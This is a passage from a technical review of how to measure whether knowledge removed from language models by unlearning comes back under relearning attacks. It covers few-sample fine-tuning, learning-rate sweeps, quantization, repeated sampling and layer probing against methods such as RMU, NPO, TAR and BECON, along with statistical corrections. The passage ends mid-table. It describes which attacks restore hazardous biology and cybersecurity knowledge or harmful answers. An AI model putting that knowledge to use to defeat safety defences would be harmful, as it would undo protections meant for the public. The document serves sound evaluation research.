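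Gradient ascent and RMU looked equally successful on Zephyr-7B before the attack. Both had lowered average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6% in the original model to close to 25%.

| Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy after unlearning, % | 24.5 | 26.5 |
| General accuracy after unlearning, % (original 60.4) | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| Forget-set gain under attack, points | 16.5 | 27.8 |
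| Share of the gap recovered | 55% | 99% |

RMU had lowered the model's general accuracy by 8.5 points, while gradient ascent had lowered it by 34 and left the model near chance on nearly every subject. A model in that state can hardly gain 16.5 points on hazardous questions unless the attack also repairs its ability to answer questions at all.

A rough calculation shows how much of each gain repair could explain. It assumes that the general damage from unlearning reduced hazardous and general knowledge by the same proportion. Gradient ascent removed 96% of the general accuracy above chance, so it would also have removed about 28 of the 29.6 points that the original model scored above chance on the forget set. Repairing that damage could explain the whole 16.5-point gain, even if there was no targeted forgetting. RMU removed 24% of the general accuracy above chance, equivalent to about 7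 points on the forget set, so general repair could explain at most about a quarter of its 27.8-point gain if the damage was as even as assumed.

This does not show that gradient ascent removes hazardous knowledge. If repairing the model brings hazardous facts back, the model still contained them. But some of the regained points may not reflect hazardous knowledge, since any working model can rule out a few implausible options. The low score before the attack was also not good evidence of forgetting.

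Broken models can also make unlearning look more robust than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack left the gradient-ascent model's accuracy on hazardous biology at 24.7% and raised its general accuracy only from 26.8% to 28.7%. The model was probably too badly damaged for 50 documents to repair, but its forget-set score alone would look like perfect resistance.

RMU on Llama-3.1-8B is a much clearer case of restoration. The attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 32.9% to 69.4%, nearly the original model's 69.8%, while general accuracy stayed at about 65%. Models unlearned with four other methods, including NPO and DPO, started between 26.9% and 64.1% and ended between 68.7% and 69.8%. If the attack had taught new knowledge, it would be a strange coincidence for all five models to end so close to the original's score. Fifty documents are also unlikely to contain the answers to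 hundreds of biology questions.

Three unlearning methods in the same experiment barely changed the model, so attacking the resulting models approximates attacking the original. The attack raised their biology scores by at most 0.7 points and therefore gave models little general help with the test.

RMU did lower Llama-3.1-8B's scores on neighbouring subjects, and the attack fully restored them. Ordinary computer security fell from 75% to 50% before recovering, and ordinary biology fell from 77.5% to 60%. These tests seem to have been very small, since the security scores change in steps of 5 points and the biology scores in steps of 2.5. On a larger set of neighbouring questions, the RMU model was within about four points of a nearly unchanged model in virology and college biology, but 24 points behind in computer security. General accuracy alone would not have revealed that damage. The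 simplest explanation is that RMU disrupted the model's performance across cybersecurity as a whole, and the attack undid the disruption for harmless and hazardous material together.

Repair is clearest when training on one body of text improves accuracy on another. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make the model Yi-6B forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code (the forget set). In the mildest version, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 65.4%, and accuracy on the retain set fell almost as far, from 65.5% to 54.0%. They then trained the model once on the forget set. Retain-set accuracy returned to within three points of the original, although the model had been trained on different texts. Forget-set accuracy also recovered, but this is weaker evidence of repair because the model had just been trained on those texts.

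Xu and colleagues call forgetting "catastrophic" when accuracy collapses on both the forget set and the retain set, and "reversible" when brief retraining restores the forget-set score. They found that when forgetting is both catastrophic and reversible, prompting, compression and worked examples don't restore the model's accuracy, because these attacks change the weights little or not at all. If an attack without training recovers knowledge, it probably didn't teach the model that knowledge, but if the attack fails, the model may still contain the knowledge and be too damaged to use it.

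The practical remedy is to leave collapsed models out of comparisons between unlearning methods, as Deeb and Roger did with their 5% limit. Repairing a collapsed model with harmless training before attacking it would not work as well. Łucki and colleagues found that retain-set training alone could restore the hazardous knowledge, so the repair might restore it before the attack begins.

### Looking at the weights

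If unlearning only hid the knowledge, an attack should move the weights back towards their values before unlearning. This is hard to check in a large model because nobody can point to the weights that hold a given fact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses networks small enough to read directly. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", in which each bracketed clause stands for one piece of knowledge. When a network has learned a clause, some of its neurons have large weights on that clause's variables.

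Kodama and colleagues erased a clause from a network in three ways: gradient ascent, a task vector, and distillation. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original network. For distillation, they trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes and counted the clause as recovered once the network detected 80% of its occurrences.

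| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All recovered, median 7 passes | 46% recovered, median 37 passes |
| Task vector | All recovered, median 10 passes | 83% recovered, median 14 passes |
| Distillation | All recovered, median 17 passes | None recovered |

The distilled network is close to a never-trained control, since its weights on the clause were almost unrelated to the original's. It therefore learned the clause as new knowledge, which took 17 passes. The gradient-ascent network needed only 7 passes on the same kind of data, and what remained in its weights probably explains the difference of about 10 passes. The last column is stronger evidence of restoration, because the other clauses contain no examples of the erased one. Networks that had the clause erased by gradient ascent or task vector often recovered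 it anyway, but the distilled networks never did.

Kodama and colleagues then compared the change in weights from the original network to the erased one with the change during retraining. They measured what fraction of the retraining change lay along the line of the erasure change. For a clause with four variables, a random change would average about 0.42. After retraining on unrelated clauses, the fraction for the erased clause was at least 0.99. They conclude that retraining reverses the erasure rather than changing the weights at random until the clause works again.

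The fraction measures the direction of the movement, not its length. A network that moved straight back towards the original but stopped after a tenth of the distance would still have a fraction of 1. So the result doesn't show that retraining undid most of the erasure, and the 54% of gradient-ascent networks that never recovered suggest that it often didn't. The variables within a clause are also interchangeable, so any training may tend to change their weights by similar amounts, which alone would push the fraction towards 1. The unerased clauses had fractions almost as high, which fits that explanation. The recovery rates are therefore better evidence than the directions, though both come from networks far simpler than a language model.

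Measurements on larger models support the same conclusion, though less directly. Siddiqui and colleagues could predict a classifier's resistance to relearning either from the distance between its weights before and after unlearning or from whether models on the straight line between those weights still performed well. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measures how sensitive a model's errors are to small changes in each weight, and how much unlearning alters that pattern. Across 11 attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B, larger changes on the forget set were associated with larger recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). This evidence is weaker than it sounds because three of the 11 had barely changed and had nothing to recover. The measure is more useful on general text, where a large change marks a collapsed model. The change there was 0.2% for RMU and 15% for gradient ascent.

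### Subtracting what the control gained

With a never-trained control, a researcher can divide a gain into parts. Write n₀ for the control's accuracy before the attack and n₁ for its accuracy after it. Then

r − u = (r − n₁) + (n₁ − n₀) + (n₀ − u).

The first term, r − n₁, is the attacked model's advantage over a model that never had the knowledge but received the same training. It measures restored knowledge, provided unlearning had not left some of that knowledge accessible. The middle term is the control's gain, which measures what the attack taught. The last term is how far the unlearned model had fallen below an undamaged model that never had the knowledge, so it measures the damage the attack could repair.

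Here is an example with invented numbers. An original model scores 70%, and unlearning lowers its score to 25%. The attack raises it to 55%, a gain of 30 points. The never-trained control goes from 35% to 40% under the same attack. Of the 30 points, 5 come from teaching, 10 from repair and 15 from restored knowledge.

The ordinary share of the gap would be 30 / 45, or 67%. Subtracting the control's gain lowers it to 25 / 45, or 56%, which still counts the repair as recovery. It is better to compare the three models after they have all had the same attack:

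corrected share = (r − n₁) / (o₁ − n₁),

where o₁ is the accuracy of the original after the attack. If the original stays at 70%, the corrected share is 15 / 30, or 50%. This measure is 0 when the attacked model knows no more than the equally trained control, and 1 when it matches the equally trained original. It needs no separate correction for guessing, because n₁ already includes it.

The division is approximate. The attack may have taught the control some facts that the unlearned model would have recovered anyway, and the formula counts those as teaching, so restoration in the example could be as high as 20 points. The formula also assumes that the attack repaired the model completely. If general accuracy is still low afterwards, the model may contain knowledge that doesn't yet show in its answers, and the corrected share will be too low. Researchers can do the same subtraction for each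 question, and the result is called excess revival.

In the image classifiers, u, n₀ and n₁ were all about 50%, while r was nearly 100%. The terms for teaching and repair are therefore about zero, and the corrected share is close to 100%, assuming the original classifier also scored near 100% on its own training examples. Few experiments on language models report all the accuracies needed for this calculation, and the missing one is usually n₁.

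## How far can a single recovery figure be trusted?

The accuracies o, u and r are estimates, although the calculations so far have treated them as exact. The value of r depends on how hard the researchers attacked the model, and all three depend on which questions were on the test. A weak attack makes the recovered share too low. The choice of questions can make it too high or too low, sometimes by more than the differences between the unlearning methods being compared.

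### A stronger attack may recover more

If one attack restores 57% of the lost accuracy without teaching the model anything, at least 57% was recoverable, and someone with more data, more computing time or a better idea might restore more. The measured share is therefore a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could restore. A share of 90% is enough to conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the model, but a share of 5% may only mean that the attack was poor.

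*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that its attack used little compute and a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) at the cautious end of the range that usually works. It adds that a stronger attack "would recover more from every checkpoint", meaning every unlearned model, and claims only to rank the methods under equal effort.

Rankings can change with the attack too. Among the Zephyr models of Łucki and colleagues, the RMU version recovered the least when the attack read answers off intermediate layers, and the most when the attack fine-tuned the model on five samples. Rankings were more stable within one type of attack in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which varied the components of a fine-tuning attack one at a time. The paper's own unlearning method allowed the least recovery in all eight variants that worked. But the amount of recovery varied a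 lot. Some variants recovered nothing or destroyed the model, and training on the forgotten examples recovered far more than training on substitutes.

### One attack at several strengths

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 5 to 1,000. The number mattered a great deal for NPO but hardly at all for RMU, where five forget-set samples restored 94% of the gap. The table below adds two NPO results from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, whose unlearned model started at 26%. The shares for 2026 use the 64.4% that Łucki and colleagues measured for the original model, because both teams started from the same version of Zephyr.

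| Attack on Zephyr after NPO | Year | Accuracy, % | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 forget-set samples | 2024 | 47.4 | 51% |
| 10 retain-set samples | 2024 | 52.7 | 66% |
| 1,000 retain-set samples | 2024 | full recovery | about 100% |
| Three passes of retraining | 2026 | 51 | 65% |
| 60 forget-set samples | 2026 | 63 | 96% |

The two teams each made their own NPO models, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. But a paper that used only the first attack would have reported recovering half of the lost accuracy, while one that used only the last would have reported recovering nearly all of it.

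The 2026 paper's own defence, BECON, tries to flatten the model's response to harmful training, so that each step of an attack achieves little. With BECON added to NPO, the share of the gap recovered was about zero after three passes, but training on 60 samples raised accuracy to 36%, or about 26% of the gap. The same attack recovered 96% of the gap with NPO alone, so BECON clearly helped, but the share was near zero after three passes only because the attack stopped early.

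The same paper reports much longer attacks in a related experiment, which tested refusal instead of unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples and measured how often the models gave harmful answers. After 5 passes, the rate was 1% with BECON and 43% with TAR, an older defence. After 100 passes, it was 53% with BECON and 55% with TAR. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. A measurement at 5 passes could not have shown whether BECON prevented harmful fine-tuning or only slowed it, which is the main reason to publish a curve of recovery against effort.

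The learning rate matters as much as the amount of training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* attacked publicly available models made with nine methods, retraining each model on 1,020 biology questions at five learning rates and testing it on 255 others. Training stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 steps. The original model scored 48.2% before any retraining, and the shares below use that figure as o.

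| Model | u, % | r at the lowest rate, % | r at the next rate, % | Share at the lowest rate | Share at the next rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 | 60.9 | 9% | 166% |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 44.4 | 57.4 | 85% | 136% |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 | 61.3 | 112% | 166% |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 134% | 164% |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR appears almost immune to relearning, but at the next rate up it no longer offers any protection. None of the nine methods prevented relearning once the researchers searched across learning rates.

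The shares above 100% come from training on questions from the same benchmark, which also lifted the original model past 60%. They don't help rank the methods either, because the stopping rule keeps most final accuracies close to 60%. The number of steps is more informative. At the second-lowest rate, the original model needed about 30 steps to pass 60%, RMU about 40 and TAR about 126, so TAR did delay recovery somewhat.

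One of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models serves as something close to a never-trained control in this experiment. At the highest learning rate, it also passed 60%, so the attack can teach a good deal. But it took 126 steps, while the unlearned models averaged between 20 and 66. At the next lower rate, it reached only 48% after all 510 steps, and all nine unlearned models had passed 60% long before then. Much of the rise in the unlearned models therefore probably came from old knowledge. The comparison is rough because the filtered model comes from a different base model, which barely learns at that lower rate even without the filtering.

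A recovered share of zero can prove little, as the paper's own defence shows. The defence rescales parts of the network so that ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model at every learning rate the researchers tried. But they also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. When they tested this, accuracy returned within a few steps.

### Summarising the curve

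Papers that run an attack at several strengths still tend to report one number. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 training steps. It converts each measurement to a share of the gap, using the probability the model gives to the forgotten answers instead of accuracy, and averages the shares along the curve. On a test about invented authors, adding the paper's technique lowered this average from about 0.33 to 0.23, with a drop in each of three repetitions.

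An average along the curve is a fair measure of how slowly knowledge returns, but it doesn't reliably show how much returns in the end. For example, a model that recovered 35% of the gap at the first step and then stayed there would average about 0.33. So would a model that recovered nothing for 8 steps, 80% by step 16 and everything by step 32. But an attacker with half an hour would have all of the second model's knowledge and only about a third of the first's.

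*RepSelect* (2026) instead tunes the learning rate until recovery levels off within ten passes, and reports the worst value reached. Levelling off is more convincing than an arbitrary stopping point, but it only shows that this kind of attack has stopped recovering more knowledge. *RepSelect* also reports an attack that exploits knowledge of its defence, which was weaker than plain fine-tuning in every case. It is therefore worth running both simple and cleverer attacks and reporting the highest recovery.

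### The error from sampling questions

Even if the attack is as strong as anyone could make it, the test contains only some of the questions that an examiner could have asked about the subject. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For an accuracy a on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from the draw, is √(a(1 − a) / n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a.

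The attacked Llama model's score of 53.9% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with all 1,273 biology questions, and would have one of 4.0 points with 157, the size of Deeb and Roger's test sets. This error matters because a test of hazardous knowledge is only useful as a guide to the rest of the subject. It wouldn't apply if we cared only about the questions on the test. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating confidence intervals, criticizes researchers for mostly reporting scores without them.

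The share S = (r − u) / (o − u) combines three accuracies, each with its own error. If r is too high by a small amount e_r, S rises by e_r / (o − u). An error e_o in the original's accuracy changes S by −S × e_o / (o − u), and an error e_u in the unlearned model's accuracy changes it by −(1 − S) × e_u / (o − u). Together:

error in S ≈ [e_r − S × e_o − (1 − S) × e_u] / (o − u).

If the three errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up, with the weights squared:

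standard error of S ≈ √[Var r + S² Var o + (1 − S)² Var u] / (o − u).

Statisticians call this kind of approximation the delta method. The first two rows below apply it to the Llama model unlearned with RMU. The third applies it to a hypothetical model that had unlearned very little.

| o, % | u, % | r, % | Share | Questions | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57% | 157 | ±20 |
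| 73.2 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57% | 1,273 | ±7 |
| 60.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 60% | 1,273 | ±67 |

With 157 questions, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, so a paper could describe the same unlearning as mostly successful or mostly failed. In the third row, the gap is only 5 points, so even the full test is of little use. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because the gap in cybersecurity was much smaller and the results more volatile.

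These margins also affect the earlier comparison of four Llama models, in which NPO recovered 64% of the gap, ILU-RMU 61% and RMU 57%. Even if that test used all 1,273 questions, each of these three figures has a margin of 7 or 8 points, so a different set of questions could easily have reversed their order. IDK-AP recovered clearly less than the others, at 19% with a margin of 9 points.

Xiao and colleagues used an even smaller test set. They held out 20% of 144 biology questions, or about 29 in any one split, so each question is worth 3.4 points. Their recovery figures of 114% and 107% came from attacked models that beat the original by 5.0 and 2.7 points, or about one question each. The attack could have taught the models something new, but the excess could also be luck. They averaged probabilities, which reduces the error. In one of Miller's examples, using probabilities instead of sampled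 answers cuts the variance by two-thirds, but this can't make up for having only 29 questions.

### Giving all three models the same questions

The formula above assumes that the three models' errors are independent, as they would be if each model answered different questions. Normally all three answer the same questions, so an easy set raises both o and r, and part of the error cancels in the share.

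How much cancels depends on how often the models agree. In the simplest case, unlearning would only remove right answers and the attack would only restore some of them. The invented model would then have lost 64 of the 1,273 questions and regained 38. Its share would be a proportion of those 64, with a margin of ±12 points instead of ±67, because the other 1,209 questions would cancel out completely.

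For the Llama model with 157 questions, the tidy case would reduce the margin from ±20 to ±12. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the unlearned model, at 28%, is mostly guessing, and its lucky guesses have little to do with which questions the other two models get right. If the original and attacked models' answers correlated at 0.4, and the unlearned model's answers were unrelated to either, the margin would be ±17.

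If the individual answers are available, the researcher can use a paired bootstrap instead of guessing these correlations. The researcher draws 1,273 questions at random from the 1,273 on the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, then uses all three models' answers to those questions to calculate o, u, r and the share. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares forms the interval. Drawing the three models' answers together preserves the correlations between them.

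Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average but makes an exception for complicated quantities. A ratio of two differences seems complicated enough to qualify. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to compare the average scores of more than two models at once.

Related questions, such as WMDP's near-duplicates, should stay together in the draw. A model that answers one correctly will usually answer the other correctly, so two such questions provide less information than two unrelated ones. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test that Miller examined, where many questions shared a passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical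 evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that holds for recovery experiments, the true margins of error are 1.7 to 2.5 times the usual ones.

### When the gap might be zero

For the invented model, even ±67 is too narrow a margin. With independent errors, its 5-point gap has a margin of ±3.8 points, so the true gap could be little more than 1 point. The delta method does not account for how fast the share grows as the gap shrinks.

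Fieller's method avoids this by not dividing. For a candidate value s of the share, it calculates r − u − s(o − u), which should be zero if s is correct. The interval contains every s for which the result differs from zero by at most 1.96 times its standard error. For the invented model, it runs from −32% to 178%, compared with −7% to 127% from the delta method.

The interval can also be infinite. *Ratios* (2007) explains that Fieller's limits are finite only when the denominator, here the gap, differs significantly from zero. With 157 questions, the invented model's gap would not, and the interval would include every number. That would be correct, because such a test contains no usable information about the share. For the Llama model, the choice of method makes almost no difference, because the gap is nine times its standard error even with 157 questions. Fieller's interval runs from 37%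 to 79%, compared with 37% to 78% with the other method.

The size of the gap therefore matters more than the size of the test when choosing a method. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that delta-method intervals can miss the true value too often when the denominator is close to zero, even in fairly large samples, and that bootstrap intervals became reliable at smaller sample sizes. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) found that a delta interval with a small correction did about as well as Fieller's in samples of 50 or fewer, and recommends it for its simplicity. The simple formula is good enough for most unlearned models, whose accuracy has fallen to near chance.

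### Keeping the best result

Researchers usually attack a model at several learning rates, test it after each training pass and report the highest score. This search is appropriate because an attacker would also look for the best settings. But the highest of many scores on the same questions is partly due to luck, which would not carry over to new questions.

Deeb and Roger's six passes at each of six learning rates give up to 36 readings on the same 157 questions. A model that only guesses would score about 32% on the best of 36 independent readings, seven points above the 25% expected by chance. Successive readings of one model are far from independent, so the real bias is smaller than seven points, but it still directly affects r.

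Choosing the best layer can raise a score even when a model has nothing to recover. For the attack that reads answers off intermediate layers, Łucki and colleagues reported the result from the best layer. The RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 31.8%, but the same procedure raised the original model's score from 64.4% to 66.2%. Applying the same selection to the original model is an easy way to check for this bias, and Deeb and Roger's ratio already does so.

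Xiao and colleagues average each accuracy over neighbouring passes, ten at a time for biology, before they take the maximum. This reduces the effect of chance variation between passes. But every pass uses the same 29 questions, so averaging can't correct for a set that happens to suit the model.

The attack itself also involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the training examples. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* repeated one of its refusal experiments three times for RepNoise, another older defence, changing only the random seed. The rates of harmful answers were 16%, 44% and 37%, while BECON's stayed between 25% and 27%. RepNoise did better in the first run, but BECON did better on average across the three. Only repeating the attack reveals this variation, because resampling the questions leaves the attacked model unchanged.

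The cleanest remedy for selection is to split the questions into three groups: one to train the attack, one to choose the learning rate and stopping point, and one to calculate the reported o, u and r. This makes the final test smaller and its margin of error wider, which is a real drawback with 157 questions but acceptable with 1,273. The result is a fair estimate of what that attack recovers, but still only a lower bound on what a better attack would recover.

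## Do the same questions come back that were lost?

The attacked RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct got about 686 of the biology questions right, but that total doesn't show whether the original model answered the same ones correctly. To find out, a researcher has to compare the original, unlearned and attacked models' answers question by question.

### Eight possible histories

The original, unlearned and attacked models each get a question right or wrong, so every question has one of eight possible combinations of results. A question counts as lost if the original model got it right and the unlearned model got it wrong. Per-item recovery is the proportion of lost questions that the attacked model gets right.

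In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-choice questions, the original model gets 700 right, the unlearned model 300 and the attacked model 500, so the attack recovers 200 / 400, or 50%, of the gap. If the unlearned model's right answers are independent of the original's, it gets 210 (30%) of the 700 questions that the original got right, which leaves 490 lost questions. Its other 90 right answers are to questions that the original got wrong.

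The table shows three ways to reach the same totals. In case 1, the attacked model regains 200 lost questions and nothing else changes. In case 2, it regains 300 but misses 100 others that the unlearned model got right. Case 3 keeps the earlier crude assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and also assumes that the attack restores exactly half of the missing knowledge.

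| Original, unlearned, attacked | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 210 | 140 | 156 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | 70 | 69 |
| Right, wrong, right (lost, then returned) | 200 | 300 | 269 |
| Right, wrong, wrong (lost, still missing) | 290 | 190 | 206 |
| Wrong, right, right | 90 | 60 | 19 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 0 | 30 | 56 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | 0 | 56 |
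| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 210 | 210 | 169 |
| Per-item recovery | 41% | 61% | 57% |
| Per-item recovery, corrected for guessing | 21% | 48% | 42% |

The share of the gap recovered is 50% in every column. That share would be possible even with a per-item recovery of 0% or 100%, because the attacked model's 500 right answers could all be among the 510 questions that were not lost, or they could include all 490 that were.

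### Taking out the luck

The last row of the table gives per-item recovery corrected for guessing in the same way as accuracy, using the formula (per-item recovery − 0.25) / 0.75.

This correction assumes that the attacked model guesses afresh, which doesn't fit case 1. At 30% accuracy, most of the unlearned model's right answers are lucky guesses. Fresh guessing would have turned many of them into wrong answers, but the attacked model missed none of those questions. Its guesses evidently stayed the same, so fresh guessing can't explain the 200 returned questions either, and 41% is the better figure. Case 2 looks more like fresh guessing, since it has 100 newly missed questions and pure guesswork in case 3 produces 125.

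Luck also affects which questions count as lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many answers change from right to wrong by chance alone. On k-choice questions, with accuracies a before and b after, the proportion is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b).

The first factor estimates the share of questions the model guessed correctly before the change, and the second is the chance that it gets such a question wrong afterwards. With a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and k = 4, the product is 0.07, so the original model had only guessed about 70 of the 490 lost questions. An attack that restored everything the original model knew would recover only about 89% of the lost questions.

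In case 3, the original model answered 400 of the 475 lost questions from knowledge rather than by luck. Dividing the corrected 42% by that proportion gives 50%, the same as the share of the gap. So the two measures agree in this simplified example once both are corrected for luck. If they still differ in a real experiment, the attack may have added new knowledge to the model or damaged some that unlearning had left intact.

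Some answers also change whenever a model trains. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained several models on 4,000 maths problems and tested copies saved during training. Answers to individual questions often switched between right and wrong several times. A list of the questions that one attacked model recovered might therefore be different a few training steps later.

### Counting a question if any attempt succeeds

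Researchers who run several attacks sometimes count a question as recovered if the model answers it correctly after any one of them. Each extra attack gives the model another chance to guess right. If the guesses are independent, five attacks that leave the model only guessing will "recover" 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the lost four-choice questions. Two would recover 44%, and ten 94%. A pooled figure of 80% from five attacks would therefore fall to about 16% after correction for guessing.

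Pooling makes sense if one leak is enough to do harm, for example when the secret is someone's address. It makes less sense if the attacker can't recognise the right answer, because someone who gets all four options from five attempts still doesn't know which is right.

Free-text answers are harder to guess, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of getting one right. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated the chance that k of them, picked at random, would include at least one right answer. The results below are for TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

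| At least one right answer, % | 1 try | 8 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

NPO's leak rate of 74.5% overstates how badly it failed, because a model that had never seen these authors reached 62.2%. NPO is a little under halfway from that control to the original model. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the control at every number of tries shown here. RULE-GradDiff, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to do well on this measure, leaks so much less than the control that it is probably avoiding right answers, including ones an ignorant model would hit by luck. That makes it safe to query, but it isn't evidence that the information has left the weights.

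They ran the same kind of test on WMDP's biology questions. The RMU model leaked more when given more tries, while the NPO model stayed at 26% throughout. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they gave it no options, it wrote gibberish. More tries are little help in finding which questions such a model could answer if someone repaired it.

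### Recovery rates from 0 to 96%

Two studies from August 2026 track individual questions through a recovery attack. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the recovery rate in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* as the proportion of successfully unlearned questions that the model answers correctly after an attack. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and used a language model to grade the free-text answers.

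None of the three attacks gives the model new information. The first draws five answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, and counts the question as answered correctly if any of the five is right. The other two allow only one answer per question. One repeats key words from the question, and the other compresses the model by storing each weight in 4 bits.

Recovery rates on direct questions ranged from 0.0% to 96.0%, and much of that spread comes from which attack was used. On Qwen3-32B, the sampling attack restored 90.8% of the questions forgotten through the attention shifting method, while the other two attacks restored none. For NPO, compression restored between 82% and 87% of the direct questions in all three models, while repeating key words restored between 25% and 34%.

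Which attack recovers more also differs between studies. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the key-word attack and defined recovery in the same way. It reported average recovery rates for that attack between 30.7% and 54.4% across six unlearning methods, nearly twice the rate from sampling. In the 2026 benchmark, however, sampling recovered more than the key-word attack in 13 of the 18 comparisons on direct questions.

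The benchmark also compares single-hop (direct) questions with multi-hop questions, whose answers follow from a forgotten fact combined with other information. A single-hop question might ask which country Louis Joseph was a citizen of (France). The multi-hop version asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. The researchers built multi-hop questions in six logical forms, including elimination and inferring that a claim is false because something it implies is false.

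Recovery was higher for multi-hop questions than for single-hop ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, method and attack, lower in 12 and equal in 2. The average difference was about 4 points, but there were large exceptions. On Llama with attention shifting, the key-word attack recovered 79% of single-hop questions and 60% of multi-hop ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* concludes that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves the surrounding relations in place, so the model can still reason its way to the answer.

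That may be right, but some multi-hop questions are also easier to guess. A model with no information about which country Louis Joseph came from could still answer "Europe." The benchmark has no control model that was never trained on the facts, and one would be hard to arrange for facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. This matters most for the sampling attack, which gets five tries. In the TOFU results, a model that had never been trained on the authors gave at least one right answer to 31% of the questions with four tries and 38% with eight. Those percentages don't apply here because the facts and the grading differ, but some of the lower sampling rates may reflect little real recovery.

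### Revival at half the original score

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did use such a control in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They worked with TOFU, so they could train a model on everything except the authors to be forgotten. They mainly asked whether traces inside an unlearned model can predict what will come back.

They looked for the traces with a method called J-Access. It takes activations from the middle and later layers, estimates how the remaining layers would transform them, and lists the words that the transformed activations most strongly indicate. If a forgotten author's name is among the top ten words but the model doesn't say it, the knowledge counts as still accessible. A score of 1 means the knowledge is as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means it is as accessible as in the control.

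Song and colleagues applied this audit to 398 public models, unlearned with eight methods. In 85% of them, access was higher than in the control, and the median score was 0.69. Unlearning had therefore moved most of these models less than a third of the way towards a model that never had the knowledge.

They then attacked a subset of the models, chosen to cover the different methods and degrees of forgetting. For the attack, they trained each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the others. Because the answers are full sentences, they used a graded score, ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's reply. A question counts as revived if its score was less than half of the original model's before the attack and at least half afterwards.

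A threshold like this turns partial recovery into a yes or no. With an original score of 0.8, a question that goes from 0.1 to 0.45 recovers 50% of the loss and counts as revived, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.35 doesn't count, even though it recovers 36%. Graded scores show how much each question recovered, but averaging them over all questions gives an aggregate share again, so it is useful to publish each question's score as well as the count of revived questions.

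Excess revival is the percentage of questions revived in the unlearned model minus the percentage revived in the control after the same attack. If 40% revive in the unlearned model and 15% in the control (invented numbers), excess revival is 25 percentage points. This is a version of the guessing correction, with the floor measured instead of assumed. The control must be attacked too, because a model can appear to recover facts it was never taught. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that store networks of facts, found that even a model retrained without the forgotten facts "recovered" some of them after further training that contained none of them.

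J-Access predicted how vulnerable a model was. Its rank correlation with excess revival was 0.35, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. Its correlation with the number of training steps needed for recovery was −0.70, so models with more internal access recovered faster. (Song and colleagues counted a model as recovered when another graded score, the average probability of the right answer, reached half its original level.) Within single unlearning methods, the correlation with excess revival was 0.45, so the audit does more than identify bad methods. A version that looked for words from the answers as well as names reached 0.71. But among models that had passed the usual tests of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would want to release, the correlation was only 0.18.

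The audit barely predicted which questions would return. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen question that returned had a higher score before the attack than a randomly chosen question that stayed lost. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal before the attack | AUROC for single questions |
|---|---|
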